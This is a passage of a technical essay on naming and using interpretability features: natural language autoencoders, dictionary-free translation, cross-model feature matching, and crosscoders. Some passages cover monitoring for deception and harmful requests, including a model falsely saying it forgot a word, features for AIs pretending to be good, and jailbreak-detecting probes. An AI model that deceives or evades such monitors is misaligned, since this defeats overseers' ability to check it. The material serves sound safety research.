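$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\right], \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

where $\mathrm{AV}$ is the verbalizer and $\mathrm{AR}$ the reconstructor. Nothing in this formula requires the description to be true or even readable. It compares two vectors, and the words between them are token integers, so the loss would be the same if the descriptions appeared on screen as codes.

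The verbalizer writes readable English because of how it is prepared. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. So before the main training, they had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize snippets of text and trained both the verbalizer and the reconstructor on the summaries. During the main training, a penalty based on KL divergence helps to keep the descriptions readable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that the penalty is meant to prevent descriptions that the reconstructor can exploit but a person can't understand. Human concepts therefore enter through Claude's summaries, before the first reconstruction.

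The finished systems recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. To check for hidden codes in the descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' meaning rather than their exact wording.

That doesn't make the descriptions true. In a 2026 experiment, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* repeated the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, but had Claude write false descriptions for the preparation. A language model then judged how many of the finished system's claims fit the text:

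| Preparation | Variance explained | Claims that fit, before the main training | Claims that fit, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two systems rebuild activations almost equally well, although nearly everything the second one writes is wrong. This is partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A system trained only on the paragraph about the end of the text explained 67% of the variance. The false claims may also vary with the text in ways that the reconstructor can learn. Paraphrasing wouldn't expose either problem, because a paraphrase of a false claim carries the same information.

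The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual documents. Anthropic's system for Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate. Of its claims about themes, 64% fit the text, as did 24% of those about specific details. But it explained less of the variance, about 61%, so better reconstruction doesn't correspond to more accurate descriptions across these systems.

Interventions provide better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line suggested it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, edited the related words to match, and converted both the original and edited descriptions back into activations. Adding the difference between these two activations to the model's own activation changed the rhyme about half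 the time, mostly to "mouse" or "house".

The descriptions can also contain information that the model doesn't give when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. With almost every phrasing of the question, the model did better from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) described the difference between the activations of a model with a secret word and those of the original model, and recovered the word in most cases.

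Merging the parts with their names makes structural work harder. If a feature has a bad label, researchers can still trace its edges, ablate it, and relabel it later. A paragraph of English has no fixed units that recur across prompts, so even checking whether two activations have something in common requires comparing the meanings of two paragraphs. Karvonen and colleagues accept a similar limitation in their oracles, which give answers without showing the mechanism behind them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they check by other means. When Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a faulty calculator that returned 492 and answered 491, the descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. The team then built an attribution graph, which showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model was processing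 the question.

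## Could names be worked out from structure alone?

A program can sometimes name the points in one activation space from how they relate to one another, but only by matching them with another set of points that already have names. The method therefore transfers existing knowledge of human concepts rather than creating it.

The idea is still worth taking seriously because the relations between features carry a lot of information. If a model relates Paris to France roughly as it relates Tokyo to Japan, their features should form a recognizable pattern. In a dictionary of 10,000 features, each feature is related to 9,999 others, and a correct name would have to fit all of those relations, so perhaps only one assignment of names would work.

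### Translating words without a dictionary

An early success of this kind used languages instead of features. A word embedding is a list of numbers for a word, learned from the contexts in which the word occurs, so words with similar uses get similar lists. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, took embeddings for the 200,000 most frequent words in each of two languages. The embeddings for each language came from its own Wikipedia, and the researchers used no dictionary, no translated texts and no information about spelling. They looked for a rotation $W$ that would lay one set of points over the other:

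1. Train a small network, the discriminator, to tell rotated English embeddings from Spanish ones. At the same time, adjust $W$ to make the discriminator fail.
2. Take the most frequent words and keep the pairs that are each other's nearest neighbors after the rotation. These pairs form a provisional dictionary.
3. Calculate the rotation that fits those pairs best.
4. Translate every word by finding its nearest neighbor in the other language.

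The third step has an exact solution. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ hold the embeddings of the paired words, then

$$W^* = \arg\min_W \|WX - Y\| = UV^\top, \qquad U\Sigma V^\top = \mathrm{SVD}(YX^\top)$$

where SVD is the singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, and $W$ must preserve distances.

The last step needs a correction, because some points, called hubs, are close to many others. Conneau and colleagues score each pair of points by doubling their cosine similarity and subtracting each point's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbors in the other language. Suppose a word whose average is 0.60 has a similarity of 0.70 to a hub whose average is 0.65, and 0.66 to another candidate whose average is 0.50. The hub scores $1.40 - 0.60 - 0.65 = 0.15$ and the other candidate scores 0.22, so the method chooses the other candidate.

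The table shows how often the top candidate was a correct translation of an English word. For comparison, it includes results from the same method with the rotation fitted to a real dictionary of 5,000 words.

| From English into | Without a dictionary | With a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| French | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| German | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Russian | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 42.7% |
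| Esperanto | 28.2% | 29.3% |

With 200,000 candidates, even the lowest of these figures is far above chance. Replacing the words in both languages with codes would not change the result of any step.

The method works only when the two sets of points have similar shapes. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tried it on more languages and got 0.09% accuracy for Finnish and 0% for Estonian. Accuracy for English to Spanish fell from about 82% to zero when the Spanish embeddings came from a different training algorithm, and to close to zero when the two languages' texts came from different fields, such as medicine and parliamentary debates.

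Some of these failures came from the search. About one run in ten on Finnish scored roughly 33%, the usual score on Turkish, so the embeddings contained enough information for at least a partial match. A later method builds its first dictionary directly from similarities in structure, and *LNMap* (2020) describes it as much more robust.

Søgaard and colleagues also found that a simple change raised accuracy to 28% for Finnish and 31% for Estonian. They started from words spelled the same in both languages, many of them names. This would not help if each language had its own codes, because there would be no shared spellings.

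### Translating between embedding models

Newer embedding models produce one vector for a whole passage. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) imagine someone who has a database of such vectors but neither the texts nor the model that made them. This person can run a different embedding model on any text.

Their method, vec2vec, passes a vector from the unknown model through an input adapter $A_1$, a shared network $T$ and an output adapter $B_2$, so the translation is $F_1 = B_2 \circ T \circ A_1$. Discriminators again push the translated vectors to look like real ones. Training also requires a vector translated there and back to return to its starting point, and requires translation to preserve the similarities between passages. Without this last requirement, accuracy on one pair of models fell from 91% to 0%.

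Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million passages for each model, with no passage in common. They counted a translation as correct if the nearest of 8,192 vectors from the second model belonged to the same passage. Between text models, 82% to 100% of translations were correct. The range was the same for models with different underlying networks, where untranslated vectors did no better than chance. The test was trivial for a few pairs with the same underlying network, because their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation.

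Accuracy was much lower outside these conditions. On medical records, which differ from the training passages, it ranged from 1% to 60% for models with different underlying networks. With CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, it ranged from 0% to 72%. The method also needs a lot of data. When Jha and colleagues had only 10,000 vectors from one of the models, accuracy was 1%, compared with 81% for 50,000. Training is also unstable, so they kept the best of several attempts.

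The translations were good enough to recover content. Jha and colleagues ran them through a tool that turns embeddings back into text. For some pairs of models, a language model judged that the output revealed information about as many as 80% of the emails in a set of company emails.

The second model supplies the meaning here, so it doesn't come from geometry alone. To find out which disease a translated vector was about, Jha and colleagues embedded disease names with the second model and looked for the nearest one. Someone had to supply those names, and the second model had to embed them sensibly. Similarly, an English speaker can use an alignment of English and Spanish to learn what "perro" means, but someone who knew neither language would learn only that two words correspond.

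The second map need not be about people, however. A system with features only for chemistry might be able to name a model's features for the elements by matching them with its own. It would have nothing to match with features for sarcasm or embarrassment, and if it always picked the nearest name, it might give them chemical names.

### Matching features across models

Researchers have also matched SAE features between language models. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same texts through two models with the same tokenizer. They paired each feature in one model's SAE with the feature in the other model's SAE whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They tested whether features that are close together in one SAE have partners that are close together in the other. For several pairs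 of models, they found that the middle layers had high similarity compared with random pairings.

That result covers only selected features. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and kept a pair only if the two features shared at least one of their five strongest tokens. Each SAE also contains features with no good match in the other, which is expected because two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds share only some of their features.

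*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoids matching features across models by training a single dictionary for four small models from different families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 12, for example, is meant to be the same feature in all four. In half the training steps, the models jointly select the active features, and in the other half, one randomly chosen model selects them for all four. Each decoder is also trained to reconstruct its own model's activation from the other models' feature strengths. When each model ran alone, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs.

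The models can then share labels as well. Ognev and colleagues wrote one description for each feature and tested it on all four models. The descriptions that passed a threshold for clarity scored comparably to those for separate SAEs. They can also attach a new model while keeping the dictionary fixed, and the existing descriptions then apply to that model's features without relabeling.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) takes a similar approach, translating four models' activations into a common space and then training one SAE there. Given the same input, two models' active features had an overlap of about 0.6, measured as the number shared divided by the number active in either model. Each model had 32 active features, so about 24 were shared ($24/(32 + 32 - 24) = 0.6$). The overlap was just as high for a model not used to train the SAE.

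None of these methods matches features without paired examples, as Conneau and colleagues did for words. The methods all give the models the same text, so each shared passage serves as a paired example. But nobody has to read the passages. If the models shared a tokenizer, a program could pair their features even if codes replaced the words. Ognev and colleagues' four models split text into tokens differently, so the program has to compare spelling to find matching stretches of text.

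### When the structure fits two ways

Even a perfect match can leave names undecided. Suppose a graph has four unnamed features. Feature 1 contributes 0.6 to feature 2 and 0.6 to feature 3, and these each contribute 0.4 to feature 4. With a row for each target and a column for each source, the edge weights are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 & 0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

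Suppose another graph has the same weights and its features are named "direction", "left", "right" and "turn", in that order. Feature 1 must be "direction" and feature 4 must be "turn". But swapping features 2 and 3, in both the rows and the columns, leaves the matrix unchanged, so $PAP^\top = A$, where $P$ is the matrix that performs the swap. Feature 2 could therefore be "left" or "right", and measuring the weights more precisely won't show which. If someone learns from outside the graph that feature 2 is "left", then feature 3 must be "right".

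More structure can sometimes settle which name belongs to which feature, too. In English, "right" also means "correct", so the named graph might have a fifth feature, "correct", with a weight of 0.3 from "right" and 0.1 from "left". If the unnamed graph has exactly the same weights, only one assignment fits. But the weights of two real models would never match exactly. If the unnamed model's weights were 0.18 from "right" and 0.22 from "left", the best match would swap the two names.

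Large maps of real languages probably have few exact symmetries, which helps to explain why word translation works. Smaller, more regular domains can have them. One example is the complete addition table for a 12-hour clock, with each hour replaced by a code. A program can identify the code for 12, because adding 12 hours changes nothing. But it can't distinguish the code for 1 from the code for 11, because replacing every hour $x$ with $12 - x$ (and leaving 12 itself alone) keeps every sum correct. For example, $3 + 4 = 7$ becomes $9 + 8 = 5$, which is right on a clock.

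Ordinary addition has no such symmetry. A program given a table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 could find the code for 1, because 1 is the only number that produces every other positive number when repeatedly added to itself. It could then count upward and name the rest. The second map here is arithmetic, so a system with no knowledge of people could name every item correctly.

### Tokens as anchors

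The tokens at the edges of an attribution graph seem to supply the outside fact that the example with "left" and "right" needed, provided the reader can see their text. If feature 2 promotes the token "left", we know what to call it. A reader who sees codes in place of that text learns only that feature 2 promotes K-1032 and feature 3 promotes K-2077. That distinguishes the features from each other, but the codes may be interchangeable too. If swapping the two features and the two codes together leaves every weight unchanged, the reader still can't tell which pair goes with "left".

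Tokens therefore connect features to codes, and only someone who knows what some of the codes mean can relate the features to things in the world. Knowing even a few codes may help a lot. Conneau and colleagues mention that Artetxe and colleagues had earlier got good results from as few as twenty translated words.

If the words in a text are replaced with codes, someone who knows English might still be able to recover them, given enough text, from how often each code occurs and which codes occur together. People break simple ciphers in much the same way. Conneau and colleagues describe a line of research that treats translation like this, with the foreign language as the ciphertext. Replacing words with codes reliably hides their meaning only from readers who don't already know the language's patterns in detail. A capable language model knows those patterns, so a labeling program that did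 well on coded text might have broken the code rather than worked without using the words' meanings.

### Newman's objection

Philosophers have debated a more general version of this problem. In 1927, Bertrand Russell argued that physics gives us knowledge only of the structure of the world outside our perceptions, meaning the pattern of relations among things and not what the things or relations are. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing beyond how many things there are.

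His argument depends on what counts as a relation. In logic, any set of ordered pairs will do. Suppose all we know is that there are three things and some relation that links the first to the second and the second to the third. We can take a spoon, the Moon and the city of Lima, and define a relation that holds between the spoon and the Moon, between the Moon and Lima, and nowhere else. These three now have the required structure. The same trick works for any structure $R$ and any collection with enough members. Assign each element $a$ to a thing $f(a)$, and define

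$$R' = \{(f(a), f(b)) : a \text{ stands in } R \text{ to } b\}$$

So the claim that some relation with this structure exists is true of any collection that is large enough.

Russell conceded Newman's point in a letter to him and said that he had never meant to limit our knowledge to structure, since he had assumed that some relations hold between perceptions and the things behind them. Others allow only natural relations, such as distance or causation, and exclude arbitrary lists of pairs. Newman had considered a restriction like this. But we then need to know which relations are natural, and we can't learn that from structure. Another reply keeps the ordinary meanings of words for observable things and treats only the rest of a theory as structure. Critics object that we would still learn little from such a theory beyond what we can observe and how many unobserved things there are.

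Newman's objection does not show that matching must fail. Conneau and colleagues fixed the relation in advance for both languages, as similarity between embeddings trained in the same way. They couldn't choose a new relation to make a bad translation fit, so getting 82% of the test words right is informative. But fixing the relation doesn't remove symmetries or explain why the points in either language's embeddings should stand for anything.

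### What a feature is about

A theory of content explains what makes a representation stand for one thing and not another. Williams and colleagues give the example of a representation that stands for cats instead of dogs or cat-shaped things. On one family of theories, a set of internal states represents part of the world at least partly because the relations among the states mirror relations in the world. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) asks whether this could be true of a model trained only on text.

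The case against working out names from structure alone starts with a thought experiment by Bender and Koller. An octopus taps an undersea cable between two English speakers on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer in place of one of them. But it has never seen a coconut and cannot connect the signal for "coconut" to the object. Bender and Koller think a language model is in the same position.

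Similar structure is not enough to answer them, because, as Williams points out, almost anything mirrors something if we are free to choose the relations. He traces this worry back at least to Newman. He follows other philosophers in requiring that the system exploit the correspondence, which involves two conditions:

- **Causal sensitivity:** The relations among the internal states have to affect what the system does. Neurons differ slightly in color, and these differences might happen to mirror something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to them.
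- **Success relevance:** The system has to do better at its tasks because the relations match. Distances in a frog's neural activity might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies.

Some evidence supports the first condition. Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick in which a model answered a question about a country's capital by adding a vector to its activation. Adding the same vector in other prompts often changed the model's output from a country to its capital, or at least made the capital more likely, but it had no effect in 37% of cases.

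The second condition is harder to meet. Abdou and colleagues found that language models' activations for color words are arranged somewhat like the colors themselves. But the models may be using only the statistics of how people write about colors, which also mirror the colors. Williams illustrates the difficulty by supposing that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people will write.

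Williams uses a model's training to decide what its task is. Pretraining rewards likely text whether or not it is true. Later training on human ratings uses a different signal, which supports a different description of the task. If raters prefer correct answers, the facts about Poland help explain which behavior the training reinforced. Williams concludes that such models may have content about the world, and that experiments have to settle whether they do case by case.

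Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, are more confident. Their main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. They accept that this response isn't enough to show that the feature represents the bridge, since any efficient predictor will contain something that correlates with the subjects of its text. But setting the feature to ten times its maximum made the model claim to be the bridge, so the feature plays a causal role. They also draw on the argument that training selects internal states for their effects, much as evolution selects organs. On this view, a state can acquire the function of representing the bridge, and activating it for anything else would be a mistake.

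Steering shows causal sensitivity more clearly than success relevance, so this example doesn't fully answer Williams's worry about color words. For naming, though, the disagreement matters less than the two sides' shared view that a feature's content depends on its history and on what its use achieves. Neither of these can be determined from the edge weights, so a feature could be about the Golden Gate Bridge even though nobody could discover this from the model's structure alone.

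### Features without a word

Matching also can't name concepts that a model uses but people lack, if there are any, because no human map includes them. The nearest name would be wrong, even if the rest of the map fit well. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that networks often rely on concepts that aren't obvious to people. They also conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that let a network generalize, and argue that mechanistic interpretability is hopeless if people can't. These claims are compatible because people can come to understand things they don't yet have a word for.

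John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people should coin new words, both for machine concepts they want to understand and for human concepts they want to convey to machines. To demonstrate the second use, they added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding. Including the word in a prompt then controlled the length of the response. Another new word made the responses more varied. People already understand length and variety, so these experiments show that a new word can control a model's output, but not that it can convey an unfamiliar concept to a person.

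Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people can learn a model's concepts without first having names for them. They used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They looked for concepts as directions in its activations that separated the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions, and compared them with human games to select those that were new to people. Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and did better on new puzzles of the same kind. Practice may account for some of the improvement, and four players are too few to say how much, but the result suggests that people can learn such concepts before they have names for them.

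An invented word for a feature is at first no more informative than a code like K-4471. It becomes a useful label once several people who have studied the examples can apply it to new cases and agree with one another. The odd-one-out test from the previous section measures part of this ability without asking anyone to describe the feature.

Learning a concept from passages of text is a semantic step, because the learner has to understand the passages. For AlphaZero's concepts, the learner has to understand chess but needs no particular knowledge of people. The weaker version of AlphaZero also learned from examples, by adjusting its weights to choose the same moves. A classifier could likewise learn to predict when a language model's feature is active, using only token integers. That step would be structural, but it would give us a second detector for the feature, and both detectors would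 still need a name.

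## What can unnamed features be used for, and who judges which ones matter?

A program can use unnamed features to predict what an ablation will do, remove parts that don't affect a measured loss, compare two models, and decide which features someone should examine first. Each use needs a numerical target, such as a logit or a loss. To judge whether a feature is relevant to a concern such as deception, someone has to know what deception is.

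### Predicting the effect of an ablation

Ablating features one at a time is slow, because each ablation needs its own run of the model. Templeton and colleagues instead estimated the effects from a single gradient:

$$\mathrm{attribution}_i = f_i\;\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}(z_a - z_b)$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature's strength, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its decoder vector, and $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the logits of two possible next tokens. The gradient measures how the difference between the logits changes with the activation $\mathbf{x}$. The attribution estimates how much this difference would fall if the feature were ablated, and is similar to the contribution that ADAG calculates for a neuron.

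In one test, Claude 3 Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The researchers compared "Sacramento", the right answer, with "Albany". Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with only three of the ten most active features. The features for the Los Angeles Lakers and for California ranked 70th and 97th by activity, so someone reading the most active features first would probably have missed them. On this prompt and one other, attribution correlated with the ablation effects at about 0.81, compared with 0.12 for activity.

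These are only two prompts, and Templeton and colleagues call the basketball example somewhat cherry-picked. Comparing "Sacramento" with other tokens sometimes identified features for trivia questions or for places in general. They chose "Albany" because it was the model's most likely alternative among single-token capitals. That choice requires some knowledge of geography, but the calculation would give the same result if both names were replaced with codes.

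### Removing what the loss doesn't need

ACDC, described earlier, removes edges when doing so barely changes the model's predictions. Removing features from a dictionary can be even simpler. Roughly 22 million features in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so a program could delete them without changing any reconstruction in that sample.

The program might still delete an important feature. A feature that is active on one token in a billion has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 10 million tokens. Averaging the loss also favors common features, just as it does in dictionary training. If a rare feature helps the model recognize a medical emergency, we would want to keep it, but deleting it would noticeably raise the average loss only if someone had included enough emergencies in the test text.

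### Comparing two models

A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one dictionary for two models. Each feature has a single strength $f_j$ but a separate decoder vector for each model. In Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, the two models are Gemma 2 2B before and after its training as a chatbot:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\mathrm{base}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{base}} + \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{base}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\mathrm{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{chat}} + \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{chat}}$$

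If only the chat model uses a feature, its decoder vector for the base model should have a length near zero. The usual score is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{base}}\|}{\max(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\|, \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\mathrm{base}}\|)}\right)$$

which is 1 for a feature found only in the chat model, 0 for one found only in the base model, and 0.5 when the two vectors are equally long. With lengths of 3 and 1, it is about 0.83.

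Minder and colleagues found 3,176 features with a score above 0.9 using the original sparsity penalty. Most of them were affected by two side effects of this penalty, which increases with the length of both vectors.

The first is a form of the shrinkage described earlier. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 and adds a vector of length 2 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.15 to the base model's. With $\lambda = 0.4$, training shortens each vector by up to 0.2. The chat vector ends up with length 1.8 and the base vector with length 0, so the feature scores 1 even though the base model has it too.

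The other side effect is that training doesn't favor one shared feature over two separate ones. A shared feature with a vector of length 1 in each model has a penalty of $2\lambda$. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same text have the same total penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well. The crosscoder may therefore show a difference between the models where there is none.

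Minder and colleagues detect both problems by finding the multiple of a feature's chat vector that best fits the base model's activations and dividing it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's. The ratio is near 0 if only the chat model has the feature and near 1 if both have it equally. They also calculate such ratios separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error to tell which of the two problems occurred. These calculations use ordinary least squares and don't require anyone to interpret the feature.

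They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in a batch of texts, a fixed number on average. BatchTopK doesn't shorten vectors, and a duplicate feature takes the place of another feature. The chat-only features from this version showed little sign of either problem. When the researchers read them, they found features for false information, for personal questions, and for several reasons to refuse a request.

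Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare models from different families. They reserve part of the dictionary for each model by fixing the other model's decoder vectors at zero. When comparing Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, they reserved 5% of the 131,072 features. These included a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Steering the features changed the models' answers in the expected ways.

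A feature's place in the reserved part is weak evidence that it is exclusive to one model, because the design forces every feature there to look exclusive. In a test on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the new design found more of the exclusive concepts than ordinary crosscoders did, but it usually gave more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking an extra one. That is reasonable as long as someone has time to check the extra features.

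To test exclusivity in the real models, they translated a feature's vector into the other model's activation space, steered both models, and had Claude rate how similar the resulting texts were. That test requires a reader, and so does recognizing that a political feature matters more than, say, one for a model's preferred style of bullet point, which could get the same score.

### Deciding what to read first

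Ranking features before labelling them can remove the need to interpret most of them. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe a method for finding out what makes people click on a headline. A program trains an SAE on embeddings of the headlines and selects the features that best predict the number of clicks. A language model then labels the selected features, and each label becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks. The selection would be the same if codes replaced the words. They report that this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

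The same approach works for comparing what two models write. In another study they cite, Tjuatja and Neubig found that the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, is better than the 7-billion-parameter version at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Probably nobody would think to test for that in advance. This approach differs from having a language model rate how interesting a result is, as in the ranking of Wikipedia graphs described earlier, because that ranking depends on meaning.

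A program can also flag unusual activity, such as rare features, features that are seldom active together, or a large reconstruction error. The malware request with scrambled spelling would have stood out for its reconstruction error. But this method can miss harmful requests, since many are ordinary, and it will often flag harmless text that is unusual. Suppose a model gets a million requests a day, ten of them are attacks, and the program flags all ten along with one in every 1,000 harmless requests. Someone then has to read about 1,010 flagged requests to find the ten attacks, which make up about 1% of them.

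### Two features with the same influence

The word "relevant" can mean that a feature influences an output, which is a number, or that it bears on something people worry about. Suppose a user writes, "I'm 68. Isn't it too late for me to learn programming?" and the model is about to answer "Yes" or "No". One active feature tracks grammar, in this case that the question is in the negative. Another tracks the user's age. The logit of "Yes" is 1.0 higher than that of "No", and the effects are linear:

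| | Grammar feature | Age feature |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Effect on "Yes" minus "No", per unit | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Total effect | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Difference after ablation | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Probability of "Yes" after ablation | 45% | 45% |

The probability of "Yes" was 73% before either ablation, if we ignore all other answers. Ranking by influence, whether from attribution or from the influence matrix described earlier, would rate the two features equally. A person would be much more concerned about the second one, because the model seems to be discouraging someone based on their age.

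More measurements would distinguish the features but wouldn't show why one of them is a problem. A program could find that one depends on the code for "Isn't" and the other on the code for "68". If it were given the rules of arithmetic, it might work out that the second code belongs to a series of numbers. But it would have no basis for classifying a number's effect on the answer as a problem.

Even when a label correctly describes what a feature tracks, someone has to judge whether that feature ought to affect a particular answer. If the user asks how much of a medicine is safe to take, age should affect the answer, and we would worry if the grammar of the question did. The user's age may also have little influence on one answer and a strong influence on the next, so low influence in one case doesn't show that a feature is harmless.

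### How researchers picked out safety-relevant features

Templeton and colleagues had far too many features to read, so they searched for the ones they wanted. They mostly wrote a prompt about a topic and checked which features were active. When those features reflected grammar and punctuation instead of the topic, they used a set of prompts, kept the features that were active on all of them, and dropped any that were also active on contrasting prompts. Claude wrote some of the sets, including one about AIs that pretend to be good. To find features related to unsafe code, the team trained a classifier on examples with and without security flaws. They also looked at the neighbors of features they had already found. Automatic labels made all these methods much more effective.

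They also ranked features by their influence on the model's output. When someone asked how to make methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in the reply represented harm in general, including drugs, credit-card theft and abuse. A program can do this ranking, but a person had to know that the request was harmful and that "cannot" would begin a refusal.

Researchers told the model to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although it can't do this. One feature active just before this reply was for inner conflict. When the researchers held that feature at twice its normal maximum, the model instead wrote the word and stated that it couldn't forget it. The researchers say they might not have predicted that this feature would be active. Reading the active features therefore helped more here than searching for a concept chosen beforehand, but the researchers still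 had to know that the model's original reply was false.

Templeton and colleagues caution against reading much into these features. A model trained on text about lies will have features for lying, but this doesn't mean that it can lie or that it does. When people asked the model about itself, one of the active features was for AI that threatens humanity, but the model might use such a feature simply to explain that it was trained to be harmless. Many of the steering experiments also set features to five or more times their normal maximum, which shows more about what a feature can do at that strength than about what it does normally. They conclude that the features are plausibly useful for safety, but that nobody has yet shown this.

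Failing to find a feature for a concept doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. The researchers estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion active features to include one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. An auditor who finds no feature for a rare kind of deception therefore can't conclude that the model is incapable of it.

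### Do the features help with real tasks?

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAE features could help detect harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test set included new jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get around a model's safety training, and some harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

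A linear probe on the full activations was nearly perfect, even on the new examples. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new examples. Training the SAEs further on chats closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

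*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. It tested probes with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAEs should have had an advantage in these conditions, but adding them to simpler methods gave no consistent improvement.

Peng and colleagues reply that these tests start from a concept someone has already named. They think SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody specified in advance. Such a concept may be familiar. A researcher knows what surprise is, for example, but might not know that it predicts clicks. They also point out that an unreliable feature does less damage in this role. Once a researcher has used the feature to identify surprise, someone can check the headlines for surprise directly and ignore the feature, whereas a harmful-request detector has no such second check.

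This explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. Smith and colleagues found SAEs useful for noticing accidental differences in their data, such as harmful and harmless prompts that ended in different punctuation. Discovering an unknown concept like this should favor SAEs, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports similar results from simpler methods on this kind of problem. Finding something unexpected with an SAE therefore does not show that the SAE was needed.

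The number of labeled examples may matter as much as whether the concept is known. With thousands of labeled examples, a probe is the obvious choice. In seven cases where SAE features steered Claude 3 Sonnet successfully, Templeton and colleagues also made steering vectors from the same one or two examples that had led them to each feature. Only two of the seven vectors worked as well. Choosing cases where the features succeeded somewhat biased the comparison in their favor, but the result suggests that a dictionary helps most when there isn't enough data for a probe.

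The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Jiralerspong and Bricken's political features are good examples of discovery, and it would have been hard to specify all of them beforehand. But they compared their crosscoder only with other crosscoders, so a simpler method might have found the same differences. The experts who used DECODE saw no coherent pattern in almost half the features of one SAE, so people using a ranking that ignores labels may see many features they can't interpret. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons are about as sparse as circuits made of SAE features, which also weakens the case for training a dictionary, at least for tracing circuits.

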